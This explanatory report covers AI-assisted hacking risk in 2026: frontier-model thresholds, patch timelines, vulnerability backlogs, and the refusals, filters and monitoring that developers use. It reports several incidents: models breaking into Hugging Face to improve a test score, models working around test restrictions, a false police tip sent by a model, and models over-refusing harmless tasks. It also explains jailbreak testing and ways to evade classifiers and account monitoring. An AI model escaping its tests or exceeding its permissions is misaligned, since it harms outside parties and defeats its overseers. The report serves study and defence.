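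In OpenAI's defence, it went public within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, and it accepted a substantial computing burden. It estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. Axios reported that chief scientist Jakob Pachocki told reporters there was "an incredible feeling of urgency". OpenAI also presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

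These facts support the view that OpenAI was late to secure its research systems. They are weaker evidence that it was late to classify Astra, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra first became able to do what the August tests revealed. When a threshold depends on testing, a model may have an ability for days or weeks before anyone runs the test that reveals it, and it may already be using tools inside the company during that time. Frequent tests during training would shorten the delay, and so would a lower threshold that triggers protections early.

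### What should follow when a model is too good?

Some people regard Critical as a reason to stop training. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 document, says the top of the scale means "do not train further" and, ideally, return to an earlier version of the model. The argument for stopping is strongest when the harm can't be undone. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, and a model that misbehaves during training can do damage before any customer sees it. Tests give only a lower bound on ability, so a model that appears to have just reached the threshold may be well past it.

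A developer loses more by stopping when its competitors keep going. Anthropic made that argument when it withdrew its promise to pause, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights gives it some support. A developer that stops alone may give defenders only a few months, but that time could still be valuable if they use it to fix flaws. Every developer can make the argument about competitors, so if all of them accept it, none will stop, whatever its models can do.

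OpenAI treats the threshold mainly as a reason to add safeguards, and releases the model once it believes they have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends this approach across a model's life, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. This lets defenders benefit from the model while the company limits misuse. The weakness is that OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on the 2025 version, criticises the framework for not saying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". The Astra decision partly supports this criticism. OpenAI published detailed test results, but its own leadership decided they were good enough, partly on the basis of an internal report that it released only in summary.

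OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, because a company could have weak safeguards and still be more protective than its rival.

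A third view is that calling a model too good at security makes little sense, because defenders need the same skill. Without Astra, the maintainers of the browser and the operating system might not know about the flaws it found. After the tests, Astra also wrote reports on the flaws and patches for them. Strict safeguards can hinder this work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive ones.

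This view is right that a threshold on skill alone is a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. But finding a flaw helps defenders only after they have fixed it, and Anthropic and its partners found that checking and patching flaws had become the slow part of the process. Attackers can use a new exploit at once, so unrestricted access could help them more for some time after a jump in ability, even if defenders gain more in the long run. How long that lasts depends on how quickly organisations install patches, which no test of the model can measure.

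### Thresholds based on the probability of harm

If the danger depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards as well as the model's skill, a company could base its threshold on the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum compares several kinds of threshold. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Capability thresholds, the most common kind for cyber risk, follow danger more closely. Meta's thresholds start from a harmful outcome, such as the takeover of a company network, which links them to real damage but requires detailed scenarios. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. It is the most direct measure of what people care about, but it is hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain.

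Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative and propose estimating the risk with a **Bayesian network**. This is a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain facts affect which others, and each link has a probability. New evidence changes the probabilities according to Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief. The method can combine test scores, expert opinion and records of attacks, and people already use it to manage risk in other fields.

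A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it could handle the conflicting evidence about a model like Astra. Suppose a company starts with a 50% belief that its model can reliably defeat hardened targets. An outside tester then reports that the model failed all seven of its hardest challenges. If the company thinks this result had a 20% chance of happening with a reliable model and a 95% chance otherwise, its belief falls to

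(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Next, the company's own experts report that the model broke into a hardened browser. The company thinks a reliable model had a 90% chance of doing this and an unreliable one had a 30% chance. If the two results are independent given whether the model is reliable, both count, and the company's belief that the model is reliable rises to about 39%.

Now suppose that releasing a reliable model without safeguards would carry a 10% yearly chance of a severe attack, and releasing an unreliable one a 2% chance. The overall yearly risk is

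0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2% ≈ 5.1%.

If safeguards cut the 10% to 4%, the overall risk falls to about 2.8%. A company with a limit of 3% could release the model with safeguards but not without them. A capability threshold can't directly reflect this difference, because the model's skill is the same in both cases.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the company had started with a belief of 20% instead of 50%, the same test results would have given a risk without safeguards of 3.1%, almost within the limit. A company that wanted to release its model could adjust several numbers. But an outsider could see and dispute each one, which is harder to do with a phrase such as "sufficiently minimized".

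Real networks need far more detail. Jackson and colleagues broke AI-assisted phishing down into measurable variables, and they acknowledge that the method has important limitations. For attacks on hardened systems, the scarcest data would be on how often attackers use such models and how often they succeed against active defenders. OpenAI has already described some of the harms such a network would need to cover. Its catastrophic scenarios for Astra are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI has not published a probability for any of them.

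Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine how much is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a single definitive limit, and no widely accepted one exists. Each company currently chooses its own, usually without stating it as a number, although most of the people who would bear the risk are not its customers.

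## How a found flaw becomes a breach

When a model finds a software flaw, whether people end up safer or worse off depends on who learns of it first and how quickly a fix reaches the machines that need it.

### The life of one flaw

Take the clinic's booking website again, where a mistake lets one patient open another's file. Suppose a researcher finds the mistake on 1 March and privately tells the company that makes the software. On 1 April the company releases a patch, and the flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known flaws. One clinic installs the patch on 3 April. Another tests it, waits for a quiet weekend and installs it in early July. A third never installs it.

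Clinics can't fix the flaw until 1 April, and before then an attacker can use it only by finding it independently or getting hold of the report. From that date, the patch and the announcement also show attackers where to look. A clinic is exposed from when an attacker has a working exploit until the clinic installs the patch. If the first exploit appears on 4 April, the clinic that patched on 3 April is never exposed. The one that waited until July is exposed for three months, and the one that never patches is exposed for as long as it uses the software.

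Faster discovery can shorten this period or lengthen it. If the researcher finds the mistake before any attacker does, and the clinics install the patch promptly, attackers never get to use the mistake. If an attacker's model finds it first, the clinics may be exposed for months before the company knows about it. Models can also help attackers turn a published patch into an exploit sooner. People also have to confirm and fix each flaw that researchers report, then install the patch, so a large number of discoveries can delay each repair.

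A real case from November 2026 resembles the clinic's. OpenEMR is free software for medical records, which an estimated 100,000 providers use for more than 200 million patients. Baines's *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) describes what happened after more than 100 of its flaws entered the CVE catalogue that month. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, published many of the flaws in two batches, on 8 and 13 November. It also set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries, with the flaws unfixed, to see who would attack them.

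The first attacks came on 9 November. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The attacks used six of the new flaws and two older ones. The intruders stole database credentials and left hidden ways to return.

Attacks on a decoy don't show how many real clinics lost records, and the 12 addresses may belong to only a few attackers. But the first batch came out on a Sunday and the attacks began on Monday, so any clinic that waited until the following weekend to install its updates would have been exposed for most of the week.

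### How long systems stay exposed

Organisations take a median of 87 days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using and 107 days to fix other flaws, according to a report by the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). The data are from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they mostly predate this year's surge in discoveries, and repair times may have changed since.

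Attackers are usually much quicker. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). In the third quarter, attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, 2026).

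*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Heaton, who works at a British consultancy, studied 1,656 flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA of flaws it has confirmed attackers are using. The median flaw joined the list 272 days after publication, and 47% took more than a year. Only 13% were on the list by the day of publication.

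Much of the disagreement probably arises because they counted different things. CISA started the list in 2021, so a flaw from 2015 counts as having taken at least six years to be exploited, even if attackers had already used it for years. The listing date is also when CISA confirmed the attacks, which may be long after they began. Heaton's figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast attackers start using a new flaw, but they show that attackers keep using old ones.

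The estimated benefit of prompt patching depends heavily on the figure used. A clinic that installed every fix exactly a week after publication would be ahead of attackers for 77% of the flaws in Heaton's data, but for only 29% by Rapid7's figure. The lower number is probably more accurate for new flaws.

### More flaws, and the small share that attackers use

VulnCheck's count of CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) also reports the milestone. CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to people searching for flaws with AI.

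VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit a steady share of these flaws, about 1.4%. If the share was the same in both years, the numbers of exploited flaws are roughly

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 670 for 2025, and

0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400 for 2026 so far.

So a constant percentage means about twice as many flaws that attackers use.

Additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws have risen more slowly than the number of published flaws. Talos, Cisco's threat-research unit, found that CVE entries rose 105% from a year earlier while additions to CISA's list rose 37% (Hinton, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, 2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025, a rise of 45%. If attackers were using a constant share of all flaws and CISA were recording them consistently, additions to its list would have roughly doubled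 too.

But CISA's list is incomplete. By early December it included none of the OpenEMR flaws, even though VulnCheck had seen attackers use eight of them. VulnCheck maintains a broader list, which may explain why its share held steady while CISA's fell.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately never divides one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the number of entries would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found flaws any faster. The share for 2026 may also rise later, because attackers have had only weeks to use the flaws published in November. The available figures suggest that the number of exploited flaws has risen by between 40% and 100%, a serious increase but smaller than headlines about 100,000 flaws might imply. The number of victims could have risen by more or less, since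 attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

Microsoft's monthly updates now fix many more flaws, few of which attackers were already using. A year ago an average update fixed about 100. September's fixed at least 974, by the journalist Krebs's count (*Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*, 2026). October's fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, the company's previous record year (Krebs, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). November's fixed another 1,093, bringing the year's total to more than 5,100 (Krebs, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft credits AI for much of the increase. By Krebs's count, attackers were already using only four of these nearly 3,500 flaws when Microsoft released the fixes, though they may have started using others afterwards.

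Attackers can also look for published exploits instead of writing their own. By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups, according to Peterson's *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026). That was 87% of the total for all of 2025, a pace about 40% faster than that year's. But AI also produced a lot of worthless material. Fake exploits for well-known flaws have become common, and the researchers most often rejected submissions because they contained no exploit code.

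### Anthropic's ledger

The best public record of what happens to flaws that AI finds is the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. It covers flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models, partly through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access. These are the totals for 2 November 2026:

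| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure for fixes, counting 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings and their statuses. Of the other entries, Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193, while 2,073 were duplicates or withdrawn.

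Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sources and found that both numbers are genuine. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released patch, whether or not the maintainer replied. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure is the better count of flaws that now have a fix.

VulnCheck calls the result a "staggering failure" because 217 is a tiny part of 37,966. That comparison is unfair, since the larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw a model produced, before anyone checked it. A fairer comparison is between the 629 patches and the 5,087 reports, which gives 12%. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data and has an interest in showing that a rival source is unreliable.

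Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The 1,654 duplicates show that Anthropic had been counting some flaws more than once, so it lowered three of its totals in November. VulnCheck is therefore also wrong to take the duplicates as a sign that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, which would be worrying because attackers could find them too.

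The backlog is a better reason for concern. By June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had fixed 97. The proportion fixed has since risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of unfixed reports has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports will be mistaken. If all were real and attackers independently found 1% of them, the attackers would have about 45 flaws with no fix.

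People are the bottleneck both in reporting flaws and in handling the reports. Anthropic says it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. It sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything. This leaves the checking to volunteers, who may have to work through exaggerated claims. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves them work, but attackers can read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

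Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A short deadline gives maintainers a reason to act quickly and lets users learn of the danger sooner. But if a project's two or three volunteers can't write a patch in a month, the deadline may give attackers the details before a fix is ready.

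### How access becomes damage

An attacker who gains access through an exploit hasn't yet stolen any data. In the OpenEMR attacks, the intruders took the database credentials. On a real clinic's system, someone with those credentials might be able to read, alter or delete every patient's record. An intruder who starts on a less important machine has more work to do. In November, Microsoft fixed 535 flaws that let an attacker gain greater privileges on a machine. Such flaws can turn access to an ordinary employee's account into control of the whole computer.

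The attacker's next step depends on their goal. A spy may quietly copy the records and keep the access for years, while a saboteur may delete them. Criminals often use ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's files so nobody can read them until the victim pays. Ransomware dominated the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter. Many criminals also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. A clinic with good backups can restore its appointments and records, but it can't make stolen medical histories private again.

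Each of these steps gives defenders another chance to stop the attack. They may notice an unusual login or large amounts of data leaving the network at night, or they may have kept the medical records on a separate system that the booking site can't reach. A patch doesn't help much at this stage. If a clinic was broken into on Monday and installed the fix on Saturday, the attacker could still return through any backdoor they had left.

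### What AI did in real attacks, and what people did

Rapid7 found signs of AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, according to Townsend. The true share may be higher, because investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. Even so, judging by this figure, most break-ins in 2026 still didn't obviously depend on AI.

Attackers using AI have usually kept the important decisions in human hands, as in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025. Moody's found no publicly documented campaign by attackers on the scale of the containment failures at AI developers. It attributes this to the cost of computing and restricted access to the best models, and expects neither barrier to last. Access became easier in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moody's also expects small and mid-sized companies to become worthwhile targets as attacks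 get cheaper.

It can be hard to say what AI contributed to a theft. One example is the largest theft of 2026, in which hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool.

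The AI tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal, whom The Jerusalem Post quoted in November, argued that it was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. On this view, the theft is weak evidence of how well models hack, since the AI that mattered was the victim's. The theft could still be called an AI attack, because the tool was part of how the thieves got in. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they lead to different remedies. Stronger limits on what attackers can ask a model to do would not have protected a company whose own tool had too much access or too little supervision. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to count the $6.3 billion as damage done by AI hackers.

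Other companies could have the same weakness. Researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had made public, but not yet for many of the others. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic, which introduced the standard in 2024. Companies that install such tools to save time may be giving attackers a new way into their systems.

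### Break-ins that nobody ordered

No attacker directed the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had set the security test they were taking and was responsible for the environment they escaped from. A human who did the same would probably face prosecution. As far as anyone can tell, the models broke in to get a better score on the test.

The incident doesn't quite fit the usual accounts of risk, which focus on how much a model would help a criminal or a spy. No such person was involved, so the model had no one to refuse. Hugging Face also couldn't have protected itself by installing updates faster, because no fix existed for the zero-day that the models used. Only OpenAI, where the models were running, or defenders at Hugging Face who noticed the intrusion in time could have stopped the break-in.

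Models have also exceeded the limits of tests run by organisations other than OpenAI. AISI disclosed in August that models had taken unsanctioned actions in its tests. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

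Most of these incidents were much less serious than the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic called the effects of its cases minimal, and the police site marked the tip as spam. But AISI's job is to test models safely, so if its precautions can fail, ordinary companies that give agents access to their networks will probably have failures too. Nobody has published a count of such failures outside laboratories.

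### The case for the defenders

Defenders have a structural advantage because one good fix, once users have installed it, removes a flaw for every attacker. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off after AI has worked through old code. If so, the record numbers of 2026 partly reflect a backlog of decades-old mistakes, and later attackers will have fewer left to find.

Some evidence suggests that defenders are getting to flaws first. In July, Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the figure would have been about six, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

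VulnCheck treats the two exploited flaws as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But Anthropic reports flaws to maintainers privately and withholds the details, so attacks would also be rare if the programme were working. The low rate doesn't show what would have happened if criminals had found the same 442 flaws first.

Large companies have sped up their repairs. Anthropic reported in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems. According to Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026), Claude found those issues across 25 open-source projects, and some of them led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to remote machines.

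These examples suggest that flaws are fixed fastest when one organisation finds them, owns the code and employs the people who fix it. Volunteers may do better when they get fewer but higher-quality reports. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that checks and proves each finding before contacting anyone. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen is describing his own product and may have chosen responsive projects, but the gap between 80% and Anthropic's 12% is large enough to take seriously.

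Models can write patches in addition to reports, which should help with the backlog. Krebs presumes that AI deserves credit for many of Microsoft's fixes. A maintainer still has to check that an automatic patch removes the whole flaw and doesn't break anything else. Checking a patch is usually quicker than writing one, but a volunteer with 40 to review may not start with the one that fixes the most dangerous flaw.

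An ambitious defense is to prove that a program can't have certain flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse), sometimes after patching a bug. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* notes that an earlier proof of this kind, for the core of the seL4 operating system, took 20 person-years.

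A proof of this kind is much stronger than a failed search for flaws, because a better model may later find what the search missed, whereas a correct proof rules out the flaw. But it covers only the property proved. Some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs, and they don't show that the clinic's website checks which patient is asking for a file. A missing check isn't a memory error, so a program proven memory-safe could still give records to the wrong person.

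So the defenders' case is persuasive over the long run and for well-staffed organisations. It is less convincing for the next few years, because programmers keep writing new code, and because a patch or a proved library protects only the people who have installed it. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its 629 patches are in wide use.

### Why installation decides so much

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of installation matters. Suppose that every day the same fraction of the remaining unpatched systems gets the fix. If half of all systems have it after m days, the share still unpatched after t days is 0.5^(t/m). If attackers have a working exploit from day d onwards, the average system is exposed for

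(m / 0.693) × 0.5^(d/m) days,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table gives the result for three speeds of installation, starting with Moody's median of 87 days.

| Half of systems patched after | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 3 | Exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 days | 99 days exposed | 123 | 126 |
| 30 days | 22 | 40 | 43 |
| 7 days | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

The speed of attackers makes little difference to organisations that take 87 days to patch. If an exploit appears immediately instead of after a month, their exposure rises by about a quarter. Patching faster would help them far more. With a median patching time of seven days, they would be exposed for 10 days on average even if attackers had an exploit immediately, a reduction of more than 90%.

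Faster attackers make a bigger difference to organisations that already patch quickly. When exploits took a month to appear, a company with a median patch time of seven days was exposed for about half a day on average. With same-day exploits, the average rises to 10 days. The company is still much better protected than slower ones, but patching at the same speed no longer keeps it ahead of almost every attacker.

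The calculation leaves out systems that nobody ever patches, so the real averages are worse. It also treats a day of exposure as equally dangerous for every organization, although an attacker is more likely to target a bank than a village clinic.

Administrators test updates before installing them, because a bad update can stop a hospital's systems as effectively as an attack. This limits how fast they can patch, and they now have far more to test. Security experts told Krebs in September that many organisations were already struggling. Some of the growth is easier to handle than it looks, because one Windows update can contain hundreds of fixes, but a company that uses software from 200 suppliers still has 200 sets of updates to follow.

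One answer is to fix the dangerous flaws first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Abdullahi recommends setting priorities by evidence of attacks, how exposed the system is and what the business would lose, as well as by severity score. If attackers use about 1,400 of the year's 100,000 flaws, and only a few of those are in a clinic's software, the clinic's urgent list could be short. But it is hard to know which flaws belong on that list before the attacks begin. CISA had still not listed the OpenEMR flaws by December, so a clinic that waited for the listing would have left them unfixed until then.

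The booking company can also make the patching decision for the clinic by running the website on its own servers. It can then install the patch once and protect every clinic the same day. But an attacker who gets in before the company installs the patch can reach every clinic's patients at once.

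## Refusals, filters and monitoring

Fast patching limits the damage after someone has built an exploit, but the developer of a closed model can act earlier by making it hard for an attacker to get the exploit from the model. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse some requests, run automatic filters on conversations, watch for suspicious accounts and review conversations afterwards. They combine these measures because each one misses some attacks.

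### Why a developer can't simply block hacking

A request to find flaws in a clinic's booking software can look the same whether it comes from a defender or a thief. Asking whether the user has permission doesn't help much, because a thief can also say yes. Anthropic writes in its account of the filters on its Fable models that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but a model usually can't check either.

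An attacker can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. The thief might ask in one conversation how the booking software checks who is logged in, in another for help testing a web form, and in a third for a faster way to download files. Students and programmers ask such questions every day, and a model that refused them all would be useless. OpenAI warns that users can spread the steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so it tries to assess the risk of the whole operation as well as each request.

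### The model's own refusal

The first safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to decline security requests that the company's policies forbid and, when working as an agent, to stop before taking a harmful action. Some of this training used simulated tasks based on real use. OpenAI also trained Astra on **jailbreaks**, prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse.

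Trained refusals work well against openly harmful requests, but less well against requests that look innocent or jailbreaks unlike the ones in training.

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests (95% confidence interval 88% to 94%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% (54% to 64%). Chance doesn't explain the gap, but the test was harder on Sol because OpenAI had used other AI models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. Sol's score is therefore weak evidence of how it handles ordinary traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's score better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar jailbreaks. OpenAI ran the test without its production filters, so the figures measure only the models' own refusals.

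Astra still helped with about one request in 12. If an attacker tried ten such prompts, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Both figures are probably too high, since real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also tests models with automated attackers that adapt over several turns, and a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

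OpenAI gave Astra a second, stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. When this boundary applies, the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally do.

### Filters on the exchange

Filters are separate from the model, so a jailbreak that works on the model may still fail against them. OpenAI checks each Astra conversation in two stages. First, a fast classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) flags conversations about security or biology. A slower model then classifies the risk posed by the response in each flagged conversation and blocks the response if the risk is high. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors patterns in Astra's internal activity as it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the system withholds the text until another check clears it.

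These filters can block work that the model wouldn't refuse, such as a large-scale search for flaws by many agents. Using two stages saves money, since most conversations have nothing to do with hacking. But if the fast classifier doesn't flag a harmful request as security work, the request never reaches the more careful check.

OpenAI tested Astra and its filters together. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, and four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and the company added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies. OpenAI still expects any model of this type to have some "universal" jailbreaks, which work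 on many different requests, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Anthropic published similar results when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. SC Media reports that the safeguards blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. An automated attacker given up to 400 turns succeeded in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% against the older Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on a complex, realistic task in its production system. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and got no help with single harmful requests.

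Within weeks, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of a newly reported jailbreak that these tests had missed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result against one known jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

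Jailbreaks also vary in severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. A company that reports one severe jailbreak may therefore have a bigger problem than a company that reports 20 minor ones.

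### Signals across an account, and later review

The thief's three questions look more suspicious together than separately. OpenAI's monitoring systems track risk by account, and when an account's risk passes a set level, it gets a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI may then watch the account more closely, switch it to stricter settings, invite its owner to apply for vetted access, or ban it. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can label each user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

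Account-level monitoring can catch a pattern that no single request reveals, but an attacker can avoid it by using several accounts or several companies' models, or by taking over the account of someone OpenAI trusts. A ban may also come after the attacker has what they wanted. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" because a defender who repeatedly tests exploits can look like an attacker.

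Anthropic has added a review of every conversation, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude gets a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. It reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

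On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Because the 78% is measured against another AI system's labels, it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

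Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful. The method would flag about 780 of them, along with 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. A company that banned people after one flag would mostly ban innocent users. The urgency score lets reviewers start with the worst cases.

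### When an agent should refuse

Unlike a simple chatbot, an agent can look at the target before deciding whether to help attack it. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company Gray Swan, bases its refusal criteria on this ability. The researchers argue that an agent should examine the target, work out what kind of system it is, and weigh that together with the user's stated purpose.

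One proposal sorts targets by colour. Government, healthcare, power grids and transport are red, and an agent should always refuse to attack them. Obvious practice targets, such as capture-the-flag servers, are green, and the agent should always help attack them. Everything else is yellow, and whether the agent should help depends on the context.

Jones and colleagues tested eight models from American companies on 20 web-security tasks, five times each. The realistic version used real websites from the red sectors, with flawed pages that the researchers had added. The right behaviour was to investigate the target and then refuse, and the models did this in 18 of 800 runs. Six of the eight refused 5% of the time or less. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%, but usually without investigating first.

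Several of the same models refused harmless work. In another version, the targets were bare practice pages that carried a real organisation's web address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one of these and none of the realistic tasks. It was therefore strict where nobody could be hurt and permissive where somebody could. Jones and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on how a request looks. They also calculate a model's usefulness to defenders as

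usefulness = share of tasks it can do × (1 − share of harmless tasks it refuses).

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 74%, mainly because it rarely refused. The study predates Astra and the Fable models, which may behave differently.

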